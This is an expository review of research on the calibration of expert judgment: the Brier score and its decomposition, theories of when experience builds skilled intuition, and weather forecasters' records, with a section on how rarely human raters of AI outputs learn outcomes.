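# Outcome feedback and the calibration of expert judgment

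## Calibration, feedback and the people who rate AI outputs

Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often their judgments prove true. If someone is calibrated, about 70% of the judgments to which they give a 70% probability prove true, and the same holds for every other probability. Calibration is one measure of how much people can rely on an expert's confidence when they act on it.

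Weather forecasters and top bridge players tend to be well calibrated, while many clinicians and lawyers are not, even late in their careers. The usual explanation is feedback. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance finds out the next day whether it rained, but most professionals wait far longer or never find out. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, found weather forecasters to be the clear exception to a general pattern of overconfidence, and suggested that years of daily practice with probabilities accounted for it. They could not confirm this, because weather forecasters also judge the same kind of event repeatedly, have to state a number, and use instruments that detect signs of tomorrow's weather. Any of these could explain part of the calibration that people credit to feedback.

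Companies that build AI systems pay thousands of people to judge the systems' outputs, and many of these people never learn whether they judged well.

### How to draw a calibration curve

A single forecast cannot show that a judge is miscalibrated, because even a well-calibrated judge will sometimes give 70% to a statement that proves false. But if a judge gives 70% to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, an example from Lichtenstein and colleagues, the judge is badly miscalibrated. To measure calibration, a researcher collects many stated probabilities on questions with checkable answers, sorts them into bands (such as 60% to 69%), and plots the share of true statements in each band against the band's average stated probability. If the judge is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal.

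The points on a calibration curve are unreliable when each band contains few judgments. A perfectly calibrated judge who says 95% ten times will miss at least twice in about 9% of such runs by chance, so eight hits out of ten is weak evidence of a problem, while forty out of fifty is strong evidence. For this reason Bickel and Kim, in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, excluded any probability that the channel had issued fewer than 40 times at a given lead time. Working experts see outcomes one at a time and seldom keep a tally, which suggests that calibration may be hard to learn from experience.

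People are overconfident when their stated confidence exceeds the share of their judgments that prove right, for example, when someone says they are 80% sure but is right 70% of the time. When overconfident people estimate quantities instead of choosing between answers, they give ranges that are too narrow. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

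Some of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. Many people will confidently give the wrong answer when asked whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, and a quiz full of such questions will make almost anybody look overconfident. Niu and Harvey (2022), in *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts*, report that overconfidence shrank a great deal when later researchers drew their questions at random from a natural population. It did not disappear, and it also occurs in perceptual and motor tasks, which have no trick questions, though the effect seems smaller there. Overconfidence also depends on difficulty. People tend to be overconfident on hard items and underconfident on very easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. So an expert who is overconfident on one set of cases might not be on another.

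### The Brier score and its parts

A curve is a picture, and for comparing judges a single number is handier. The standard one comes from Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought. For an event that either happens or does not, the modern version is

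Brier score = average of (f − d)²

where f is the stated probability and d is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its values are twice as large.)

Forecasters expect the lowest, and so best, score when they state what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but states f, their expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Their choice of f affects only the first term, which is zero when f equals p and positive otherwise.

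In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the score splits into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all cases in which the event happens, so it depends only on the cases. Calibration error and resolution are both computed by grouping cases to which the judge gave the same probability. Calibration error is the squared gap between that probability and the share of the group in which the event happened, averaged over all cases. Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and b, also averaged over all cases. It measures how well the judge's probabilities separate cases that turn out differently, and higher resolution lowers the score.

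In a hypothetical example, three judges forecast the same 100 events, half of which happen. Judge A gives 50 of them an 80% chance, and 40 of those happen. A gives the other 50 a 20% chance, and 10 happen. In the first group, A's squared error is 0.04 for each of the 40 events that happen and 0.64 for each of the 10 that don't, for a total of 8. The second group is symmetrical and adds another 8, so A's average squared error is 0.16. Judge B sorts the events into the same two groups but gives them chances of 95% and 5%. Judge C gives every event a 50% chance.

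| Judge | Stated probabilities | Base-rate uncertainty | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 20% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| B | 95% and 5% | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 |
| C | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

C is perfectly calibrated, but C's forecasts don't help anyone tell one case from another. Brier noted from the start that a good match between stated and observed frequencies does not establish that forecasts are useful, and that the most useful ones generally lie near the ends of the scale. B knows as much as A but expresses it badly. Anyone who has B's record can easily correct this by reading "95%" as "80%", which recovers A's forecasts, but no such relabeling would make C's forecasts more useful.

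Resolution doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A judge who said 20% wherever A says 80%, and 80% wherever A says 20%, would have the same resolution as A, 0.09, but a very poor score of 0.52, entirely because of calibration error.

Meteorologists often mark these relations on the calibration curve. Bickel and Kim draw a horizontal line at the base rate, where the points of a judge with no resolution would lie, and a second line halfway between the first and the diagonal. A forecaster whose points fall on the halfway line does no better than someone who forecasts the base rate every day, because calibration error exactly cancels resolution.

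Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that analysts usually have to round forecasts into bands to compute the split, that the resulting estimates are biased, and that the parts are hard to interpret when the questions are of many different kinds. Comparing raw scores across professions is even more misleading, because a low score can come from the rarity of the outcome. A doctor who tells every patient that they have a 2% chance of a disease that 2% of them have will score 0.0196, far better than Judge A, while knowing nothing about any particular patient.

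### Accuracy and calibration

If A and B had to answer yes or no, each would be right on 80 cases out of 100, but B's average confidence is 95%, which is 15 points too high. This overconfidence shows only when we average B's confidence in B's own answers. B's forecasts of the event's probability average 50%, and half the events happen, so by that measure B seems to have no bias. A person can become more accurate without getting better at knowing when they are right, and can become calibrated, as C is, without knowing much.

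Studies of training do not always separate better calibration from better accuracy. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, 125 Dutch interns diagnosed chest X-rays. Some received no feedback, some learned whether each diagnosis was right, and some also received an explanation of why a certain diagnosis was correct. On ten further X-rays, the interns' confidence tracked their accuracy best in the group given explanations (R² of 0.19, against 0.12 for those told only whether they were right and 0.05 for those given no feedback). But accuracy had also improved, so the researchers could not tell whether the interns had become better at judging their own confidence or better at reading X-rays. R² is also closer to a measure of resolution than of calibration in the strict sense, because adding 15 points to everybody's confidence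 would leave it unchanged.

### Four things called feedback

Outcome feedback means learning, case by case, what happened or what the right answer was. It is quick and easy to provide, and easy to understand, but it is noisy. Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues (2003), in *Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting*, describe how forecasters focus on the latest observation, see a pattern in what is partly chance, and overreact. Outcome feedback is also hard to use for calibration, because a single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 95% chance and it doesn't happen, they can't tell whether this was one of the misses that a 95% forecast allows for.

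Performance feedback is a summary of a judge's accuracy or calibration over many cases. In *Thinking without knowing*, a study of unjustified confidence about blackjack strategy, an experimenter took about a minute to show each participant a graph of their own calibration. Someone might see, for instance, that they had been right 85% of the time when they claimed to be certain. B could use a graph like that at once. Averaging removes much of the noise, at a price: as Goodwin and colleagues note, a summary needs a fair number of judgments behind it, it lags when circumstances change, and each measure covers only one aspect of performance. Somebody also has to have written the forecasts down. (Usage varies at the border. Niu and Harvey count a bare "right" or "wrong" after each answer as performance feedback, as the interns' trial did, but a verdict on one case is as noisy as any other single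 outcome and fits better under outcome feedback.)

Feedback can also explain which cues matter. A teacher who learns only that a forecast of a student's exam grade was too high can't tell whether to give less weight to past grades or more to missed classes. The teacher can learn this from statistics about the task or from a model of their own judging habits. This kind of feedback mainly affects resolution, so it is what C lacks, while B could receive a lot of it and stay overconfident.

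When outcomes are missing, the easiest feedback to get is another person's opinion, such as a colleague's second reading, a supervisor's correction or a reviewer's score. Its value depends on whether that person knows something about the truth that the judge does not. If both had the same training and share the same blind spot, their agreement can make the judge more confident but no more accurate.

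### What raters do

Raters score or compare AI outputs to train or evaluate a model. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes hundreds of contractors who do this for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several of the chatbot's replies. Raters commonly give pairwise preference labels, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes as records of which of two outputs a rater prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on such labels. Developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of output that raters chose. They then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well with the reward model, so a rater's opinion of a few replies affects answers to questions that no rater has seen. Some developers skip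 the reward model and train on the preferences directly, and some replace or supplement human raters with AI judges that work from written principles. RLHF assumes that raters recognize good output, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes. Whether raters agree with one another is easier to check, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most of the major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methods sections.

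Many raters never see an outcome, and some tasks hardly have one. A computer can run code and check the result, but no objective test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to write detailed criteria for good work, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"). In other tasks the outcome comes later, and to somebody else. Whether shopping advice was any good depends on what the customer bought and how it turned out, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *RLHS* that a rater who scores the advice right after the conversation is in effect predicting both. OpenAI's contractors do not see the user's name, so they could hardly ask afterwards, and the pace of the work leaves little time to do so. One rater of Google's products had ten minutes for each task, according to a Guardian report quoted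 in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). A bare preference label also doesn't include a probability, so even a rater who learned the outcomes couldn't draw a calibration curve unless someone had asked how sure they were. Some raters do get other people's opinions. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review and comment on the others' work, generally without knowing any more than the rater about what happened to the user.

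## Theories of when experience produces sound intuition

Most psychologists who study expertise think practice produces sound intuition only under certain conditions, so years of practice may not be enough for raters who never learn what became of the user. The best-known statement of those conditions is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009). Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition goes wrong, while Klein had spent much of his studying firefighters, nurses and others whose intuition is often excellent. They expected to disagree about when a professional's intuition deserves trust, but found that they gave nearly the same answer.

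### Intuition as recognition

"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) starts from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In Simon's account, a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has stored in memory, and that memory supplies the answer.

Much of the early evidence came from chess. Simon and William Chase estimated that a master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns at sight, so a good move comes to mind without much calculation. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a test of this idea. Masters who glance at a board can reconstruct it far better than novices can if the position could come up in a real game, but they have no advantage on random boards. Their advantage therefore comes from stored chess knowledge rather than a better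 memory.

Klein and his colleagues found that most fire commanders thought of only one option, imagined carrying it out, and changed it if they foresaw a problem. The researchers had expected them to choose between two. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first could not say how they knew. Interviewers went through particular cases with the nurses to identify the cues they had used. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

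If intuition is recognition, it can be skilled only where there is something to recognize. Kahneman and Klein therefore require valid cues, which are things an observer could identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The validity of an environment is the strength and stability of these relationships. Experts need not be able to name the cues, just as a child can tell a dog from a cat without being able to explain how. The cues also need not make the outcome certain. Bridge and poker count as high-validity games because a skilled player finds better bets, even though any single bet may lose. Picking stocks has very low validity because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price.

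The person must also have had a chance to learn the cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. The amount of practice needed is less clear than the popular figure of 10,000 hours suggests. Larrick and Feiler report that some chess players became grandmasters after only 3,000 hours. They also point out that researchers arrived at the 10,000-hour figure by counting the hours of people who had succeeded, many of whom were probably gifted to begin with.

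A judgment feels much the same whether or not these conditions held, because people without skill also retrieve answers from memory. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half of the students at the most selective American universities give the wrong answer, and the figure reaches 90% at somewhat less selective ones. Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence often depends on the consistency of the information rather than its quality, so several weak pieces of evidence that repeat one another can make a person very sure. They advise people to assess an intuition, including one of their own, by looking at the environment and the judge's history of learning in it.

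Kahneman and Klein's claim that confidence is a poor guide does not extend to calibrated experts, whose confidence is a very good guide. They accept the saying that true experts know when they don't know, and add that nonexperts lack this awareness. So a person's confidence is informative once we know that they are an expert at the task in question, but we can't use it to establish that they are one.

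### Fractionated expertise

Kahneman and Klein took much of their evidence about particular professions from Shanteau's earlier review, *Competence in experts* (1992). Shanteau suggested that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers, who tended to find flawed judgment, had mostly looked at fields that deal with human behavior, such as clinical psychology. Cognitive scientists, who tended to find impressive skill, had looked at fields such as physics, where the objects of study are stable.

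Shanteau found evidence of expertise in livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists.

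Kahneman and Klein call this last pattern fractionated expertise, meaning skill in some of a job's tasks but not others, and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Larrick and Feiler note that a financial analyst can estimate what a share is worth, because a simple rule based on earnings gives most of the answer. Hardly anyone is reliably good at predicting how that same share's price will change. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) drew the same lesson about judges, a profession on the unfavorable list, arguing that researchers should assess expertise task by task.

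Kahneman and Klein had different professionals in mind when they considered whether experts notice the limits of their expertise. Klein was thinking of weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, who usually refuse to give opinions outside their own area, perhaps because they would directly suffer the consequences of a mistake. Kahneman was thinking of psychotherapists, finance professionals and intelligence analysts, who may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but only sparse, late and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones. Success with short-term judgments could easily make them confident about long-term ones. If so, a calibration score averaged over all of a professional's judgments could hide serious overconfidence in one part of the job.

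Shanteau also listed ten features of tasks that favor good expert judgment. Experts do well when they judge things rather than behavior, when those things stay the same and experts agree about what they are looking at, and when problems are predictable, repetitive and easy to break into parts. It also helps if feedback, objective analysis and decision aids are available and if people accept that some errors will happen. These features tend to occur together. A grain inspector's work has nearly all of them and a clinical psychologist's has almost none, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the difference in performance is due to feedback. Test pilots are a more useful case because they do well even though they hardly deal with things that stay the same, which suggests that this feature at least is not essential.

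### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth (2001) argued that whether experience produces sound intuition depends mainly on feedback. In what he called a kind environment, people get prompt, accurate feedback and can safely learn from experience. In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading. His standard contrast is between meteorologists, who work in a kind environment, and emergency-room physicians, who see how patients respond in the first hours but rarely learn what happens to them in the long run. Even when physicians do find out, Larrick and Feiler observe, later treatment and the patient's own behavior make the outcome hard to interpret. Misleading feedback can be worse than none, as with a doctor Hogarth describes whose predictions of typhoid came true because he was spreading the disease himself.

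In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) restated the idea more exactly by separating the setting where a person learns, L, from the target setting where the person uses what they learned, T. An environment is kind if the elements of L and T match closely, and wicked if they don't. L may be only a part of T, it may contain things that are not in T, or the two may overlap partly or not at all. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives an example in which L is only a part of T in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019). A large computer system can be in so many states that nobody who runs it will have seen them all, and in security, an attacker is also trying to create states that nobody has seen.

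This version covers a case that sorting feedback into good and bad misses. A trainee who practices on easy cases and gets a correct answer after each one has excellent feedback, but may be badly overconfident when hard cases arrive. Comparing L with T also helps locate the source of an error. Hogarth and colleagues say that if the two match, any remaining errors must come from the person, for example from combining the information badly. If they don't match, the task itself may explain the error. Brooker quotes Anatoly Dyatlov, who was in charge at Chernobyl on the night of the accident, asking international investigators how the operators should have compensated for design errors they did not know about. Like most professionals, the operators could see only L, and they couldn't check how well it matched T until they were already working in T.

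Hogarth's distinction differs from Kahneman and Klein's conditions, though writers often treat them as the same theory. Betting on coin flips shows the difference. The bettor gets instant, clear feedback, and the flips they learn from are just like the ones they will bet on, so the environment is perfectly kind in Hogarth's sense. It also has zero validity in Kahneman and Klein's sense, so no skill at calling heads or tails can develop. Both descriptions are correct because they concern different kinds of learning, and anybody can still learn from the feedback that a fair coin comes up heads half the time.

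### Turning a feeling into a number

None of these accounts was designed mainly to explain calibration. The psychologist Gideon Keren (1987) came closer in a study of how well bridge players estimate their chances. He argued that good calibration requires the cases a person judges to be related. Bridge players make the same kind of estimate hand after hand, so what they learn from one hand applies to the next. In a general-knowledge quiz, learning that potatoes come from Bolivia and not Ireland doesn't help with a question about rivers.

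Keren also distinguished between forming a feeling of certainty and turning that feeling into a number. Either step can go wrong without the other. Judge B, whose "95%" should have been 80%, went wrong only at the second step. A surgeon who has never had to express doubt as a percentage might do the same when a researcher asks for one. The surgeon's calibration curve would then look bad even if their sense of which operations were risky was excellent.

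Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives four conditions for good probability judgment. The events must be of the same type and recur, it must be clear whether they happened, feedback on performance must be available and usable, and the judge must have experience with probabilities. Bolger thinks that few professions meet all four conditions, but that weather forecasting and bridge do. Life-insurance underwriters have little chance to learn from their mistakes. In one company he and his colleagues studied, underwriters never reviewed claims made more than five years after the customer took out the policy.

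The psychologist Berndt Brehmer (1980) doubted that people learn much from experience of chance events. He reviewed experiments in which a cue predicted an outcome only some of the time and people saw the outcome after each trial. Even after a lot of practice, they did not find the best strategy. Brehmer argued that people look for rules that always work. When a rule fails, they drop it and try another, and when they run out of rules, they tend to conclude that there is no pattern, without considering that a rule might hold, say, 70% of the time.

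This is compatible with Kahneman and Klein's description of human learning as normally quite efficient, because they were describing simple, valid cues with rapid feedback, while Brehmer was writing about cues that often fail. Calibrated bridge players don't quite refute him either, because they know from the start that chance determines the deal, and they can learn the odds from books. Larrick and Feiler cite Brehmer for the view that people left to themselves will often attend to the wrong cues. They conclude that practice works best after somebody has taught the learner what to look for, which gives experience a smaller role than the usual account of forecasters does.

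### Prediction or label

This theory is easy to use circularly, by calling an environment valid because experts do well in it and then explaining their success by its validity. Kahneman and Klein come close to this when they discuss political forecasting. They write that the result of Philip Tetlock's long study of expert political forecasts was not obvious when he began. Experts failed so consistently to beat well-read amateurs that Kahneman and Klein suggest the problem must lie in the environment. They support this with a thought experiment about how different the twentieth century would have been if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born female. But the experts' failure can't by itself show whether politics contains no useful cues or contains some that nobody has learned.

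They reach the opposite diagnosis for baseball scouts, who had ample opportunity to learn but still gave too much weight to cues such as a player's appearance. The diagnosis differs because statisticians later showed that better cues existed, and that teams had been overvaluing speed and undervaluing patience and power at bat. Without that analysis, scouting might now be a textbook example of a low-validity environment.

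So a fair test needs a measure of validity that does not depend on how the experts performed. For decades, researchers who follow the psychologist Egon Brunswik have fitted a statistical model to the task to estimate how well all the available cues together predict the outcome. This shows roughly how well a judge could do, though only from recorded cues. Economic theory can also help, since the argument about stock prices gives a reason to expect stock pickers to fail even before anyone looks at their results. Experimenters can go further and change the task themselves. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics*, for example, varied how structured the problems were to test the prediction that experts have the greatest advantage over novices when there is a moderate amount of structure.

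Kahneman and Klein make one claim that could easily turn out false, which is that people will find simple and valid cues where they exist if they get enough experience and enough rapid feedback, unless the feedback misleads. They note that studies comparing clinicians with statistical formulas have not produced a clear case in which the clinicians missed a highly valid cue that the formula used. In a review of 136 such comparisons, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, the formulas did better in 63, the clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to weak cues, which formulas detect more easily and use more consistently than clinicians do.

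Soil judges are a difficult case for the claim. They are on Shanteau's favorable list, and they can check their judgments against readily available laboratory measurements. Yet Bolger reports an experiment in which expert soil judges relied on materials irrelevant to the distinctions they had to make. He suggests that these materials may matter in other tasks soil judges often do, and that the experts considered them out of habit or to rule something out. He may be right, but this is the kind of explanation people come up with only after seeing the result. The theory is most trustworthy when someone has measured validity and feedback before the result is known, and few of the classic examples meet that standard.

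### Accuracy or calibration

Kahneman and Klein write mostly about skill, which corresponds mostly to resolution in the Brier score. The validity of the cues limits resolution, because no judge can separate cases that the cues don't separate. It doesn't limit calibration in this way, since Judge C, who gave every event the same 50% chance, needed no cues to be calibrated. Consistent with this, Bolger's four conditions for good probability judgment don't include predictability, although he elsewhere lists low predictability among the obstacles to expertise in general.

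The poor calibration of people who forecast stock prices therefore needs a further explanation. Bolger cites a 1972 study in which experts' forecasts of stock prices were worse than those of someone who, like Judge C, gave the same probability every time. The market explains why these experts could not pick winners, but not why they thought they could. Kahneman and Klein attribute this belief to lucky successes, which people mistake for skill, and to feedback on easier tasks, which adds to their confidence. Stock prices are published every day, so missing outcomes can hardly be the only cause. Perhaps nobody added the outcomes up, or perhaps, as Brehmer would expect, the forecasters kept seeing rules in what was mostly noise.

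Good cues do not guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. Bolger cites an early study in which weather forecasters were as overconfident as anybody else, and later American studies in which forecasters who had used numerical probabilities for years were very well calibrated. Both groups learned the outcomes promptly. This fits Keren's view that people need separate practice in expressing their judgments as probabilities, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

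### Necessary or sufficient

Kahneman and Klein say that skilled intuition requires both valid cues and prompt feedback, and that where both exist, people with enough talent will eventually develop skill. The second claim is hard to refute because anyone who fails may have lacked talent, but a lack of talent does not plausibly explain the failures of baseball scouts as a profession. Valid cues and prompt feedback are not sufficient, because people also need practice that challenges them. Larrick and Feiler point out that people stop improving without it, so 10,000 hours of tennis against beginners will not produce a champion, however quickly and clearly each point ends.

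Somebody has to have seen the outcomes, but it is less clear that each person needs their own feedback. Medical students learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they meet a patient, and people learn which mushrooms are poisonous without eating them. Larrick and Feiler call this collective learning. For example, the researchers who had drawn out the neonatal nurses' cues went on to build a course that taught new nurses to recognize infection early. In clinical psychology, where patients' outcomes are often unclear, a review of more than fifty comparisons that Bolger summarizes found that training improved accuracy and that experience added almost nothing.

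Knowledge borrowed from others can make only some judgments well calibrated. A doctor who reads in a table that 30% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease can give a well-calibrated 30% to a patient who fits the table. But when the doctor goes by instinct and feels 90% sure, only a record of the doctor's own judgments and their outcomes can show how often that feeling is right. The case for personal feedback is therefore strongest when the probability comes from a feeling, and it supports performance feedback more than outcome feedback.

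The theories make different predictions for different kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What the theories predict | What would count against them |
|---|---|---|
| Records of meteorologists and bridge players | Good calibration on familiar, recurring events and worse calibration on rare ones | Equally good calibration on both |
| Records of clinicians, lawyers and others who learn outcomes late or never | Overconfidence that does not shrink over a career | Good calibration in people who have never seen outcomes or borrowed others' statistics |
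| Cases in which a judgment affects which outcomes appear | Growing confidence without growing accuracy | People allowing for the missing or distorted outcomes |
| Simulated systems with delayed consequences | Worse learning as delays lengthen, even when the cues stay valid | Practice removing the effect of delay |
| Experiments and training trials that add feedback | Better calibration from summaries of a judge's record, better resolution from explanations of the cues | No improvement, or one that disappears on new cases of the same kind |

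## Forecasting records of meteorologists and bridge players

Lichtenstein and colleagues report that in 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that weather forecasters attach a number to every prediction. American forecasters were slow to adopt the idea. *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (Winkler and Murphy, 1975) traces regular rain probabilities to 1955, when the Travelers Weather Service began issuing them in Hartford, Connecticut. The National Weather Service was issuing them in Los Angeles by 1956 and in San Francisco by 1957, and extended the practice nationwide in 1965.

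Officially, the probability in a precipitation forecast is the chance that at least 0.01 inches will fall at a given point in the forecast area, averaged over all points in the area. Forecasts are checked against one official rain gauge, so forecasters get a clear outcome within a day or two. However, they disagreed about what they were forecasting. In a survey of almost 700 forecasters, only 40% preferred the official definition, and 36% preferred the chance of rain somewhere in the area.

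Allan Murphy, who had split the Brier score into its three parts, spent much of the 1970s checking these forecasts with Robert Winkler of Indiana University. In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) concluded from routine forecasts and special experiments that forecasters could give reliable (the meteorologists' word for calibrated) probabilities for both precipitation and temperature. The forecasts were also informative. According to Bickel and Kim, the Brier score of the Weather Service forecasts in that study was about 31% better than the score from forecasting the base rate every day.

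### Unfamiliar probabilities in St. Louis and Denver

Fourteen forecasters in St. Louis took part in an experiment from November 1972 to March 1973. They produced 771 sets of forecasts, each for a 12-hour period, though five of the forecasters produced 83% of them. Each set included the usual probability of rain for the metropolitan area, separate probabilities for five rain gauges, the share of the area that the forecaster expected to get wet, and the probability of rain at one or more of 20 gauges.

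Winkler and Murphy judged all of these forecasts "quite reliable" except those for rain somewhere in the area, which were considerably too low. Murphy and Winkler (1973), in *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, counted 59 sets in which the forecaster gave a lower chance of rain in the area than at one of the gauges. These forecasts are inconsistent, because rain at a gauge is also rain in the area. In most of the other sets, the forecasters repeated their highest figure for any gauge as the figure for the area.

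This comparison is unusually informative about cause because the same people made both kinds of forecast on the same days from the same information. They were well calibrated on the number they published every day but poorly calibrated on a closely related one they did not normally publish. They probably got no prompt feedback on the second number either, since the readings from the 20 gauges reached the researchers only later. A lack of meteorological knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference. The forecasters may have misunderstood the definition, though the researchers had printed it on every response sheet.

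In an experiment in Denver, four weather forecasters attached probabilities to their temperature forecasts, which they did not normally do. Two of them chose temperature ranges that they thought had a 50% or a 75% chance of containing the next high or low. Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained it 45% of the time and the 75% ranges 73% of the time, close to the stated chances. The other two forecasters put probabilities on ranges of a fixed width and were overconfident. They gave five-degree ranges an average chance of 60%, but 46% of these contained the temperature. They gave nine-degree ranges an average chance of 80%, but 66% contained it.

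Only two people used each method, so it is unclear whether the method or the people made the difference. But the results of the pair who did well don't fit well with the view that people need long practice with each kind of probability, because that pair had been given only a meeting, detailed instructions and encouragement to try a few practice forecasts. Perhaps years of stating rain probabilities had taught them something that carried over to temperature.

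### Thirteen million forecasts

Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined a much larger record. Over two years they collected 12.8 million rain probabilities for 734 places in the United States from the websites of the National Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather, a company that supplies forecasts to other businesses.

Most of the Weather Service's probabilities failed a calibration test that allowed only as much error as chance would produce 99% of the time. These failures are less serious than they sound, because the test is strict with large samples. If a forecaster says 40% on 20,000 occasions, it allows an error of less than one percentage point in either direction. It also treats every forecast as independent, although a single storm can determine the outcomes of hundreds of them. In the warmer months, next-day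 forecasts of 10% and 90% were well calibrated, and those between 40% and 80% were about five points too low. Three days ahead, the average forecast in those months was 15.8%, while rain fell 21.9% of the time. Some of this gap may be artificial, because the Weather Service's site generally left out chances below 20% and the researchers counted a blank as zero.

Forecasts for more distant days were much worse. The table shows skill scores for October to March. A skill score is the fraction by which a forecaster's Brier score improves on the score from always forecasting the base rate, so a negative skill score means the forecaster did worse than that.

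| Days ahead | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel | CustomWeather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.469 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| 3 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.345 |
| 6 | not included | 0.117 | 0.154 |
| 7 | not included | 0.056 | −0.099 |
| 8 | not included | −0.041 | −0.124 |
| 9 | not included | −0.080 | −0.171 |

(CustomWeather forecasts rain over 24 hours rather than 12, so its scores are not strictly comparable with the others.)

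Forecasters inevitably lose some skill at nine days, because weather that far ahead is hard to predict. But they can stay calibrated by forecasting the base rate, as Judge C did. The Weather Channel instead published confident forecasts. In their earlier and smaller study, Bickel and Kim found that it had given a 60% chance of rain nine days ahead more than 2,300 times. Rain followed its nine-day forecasts no more than 32% of the time, whatever probability it had given.

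The causes seem to have been procedural. The Weather Channel's meteorologists rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, so the public saw raw computer output. CustomWeather's founder told the researchers that the company's data for those days contained no real probabilities and that it had to derive them from predicted rainfall totals. The Weather Channel also deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance, because it thought people would take it as an admission of ignorance.

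A lack of outcome data can't explain these failures. A rain gauge records the outcome of a nine-day forecast as clearly as that of a one-day forecast, and either company could have drawn a calibration curve from public data. Bickel and colleagues point out that the companies could use the published results to correct their forecasts, which would give them positive skill at every lead time.

Human forecasters could also publish badly calibrated probabilities despite seeing outcomes every day. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times in Bickel and Kim's data, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. The forecasters' software may have caused the error. They could not edit a probability directly, so they changed the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder," and a program adjusted the numbers to match. The program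 seems to have treated all chances below 30% as nearly equivalent. A published forecast can therefore be badly calibrated even if the forecaster has good judgment.

### What forecasters have besides feedback

Weather forecasters get a lot of help from computers. *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology*, a 1984 review, reports that the Weather Service was already using statistical methods to produce probabilities for many kinds of weather. If forecasters just copied a well-calibrated computer, their calibration would be weak evidence about how people learn.

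Murphy and Winkler tested how much forecasters relied on such guidance. At offices in Great Falls, Montana, and in Seattle, 15 forecasters gave a probability of rain after looking at all the available information except the computer's probability. They then saw the computer's figure and gave their probability again. When the computer's figure differed from their first one, they moved on average about a fifth of the way toward it, and their scores hardly changed. The computer had scored slightly better than the forecasters in Great Falls and slightly worse in Seattle. These forecasters were therefore not just copying the computer, although the experiment probably understates its influence because they saw its figure last.

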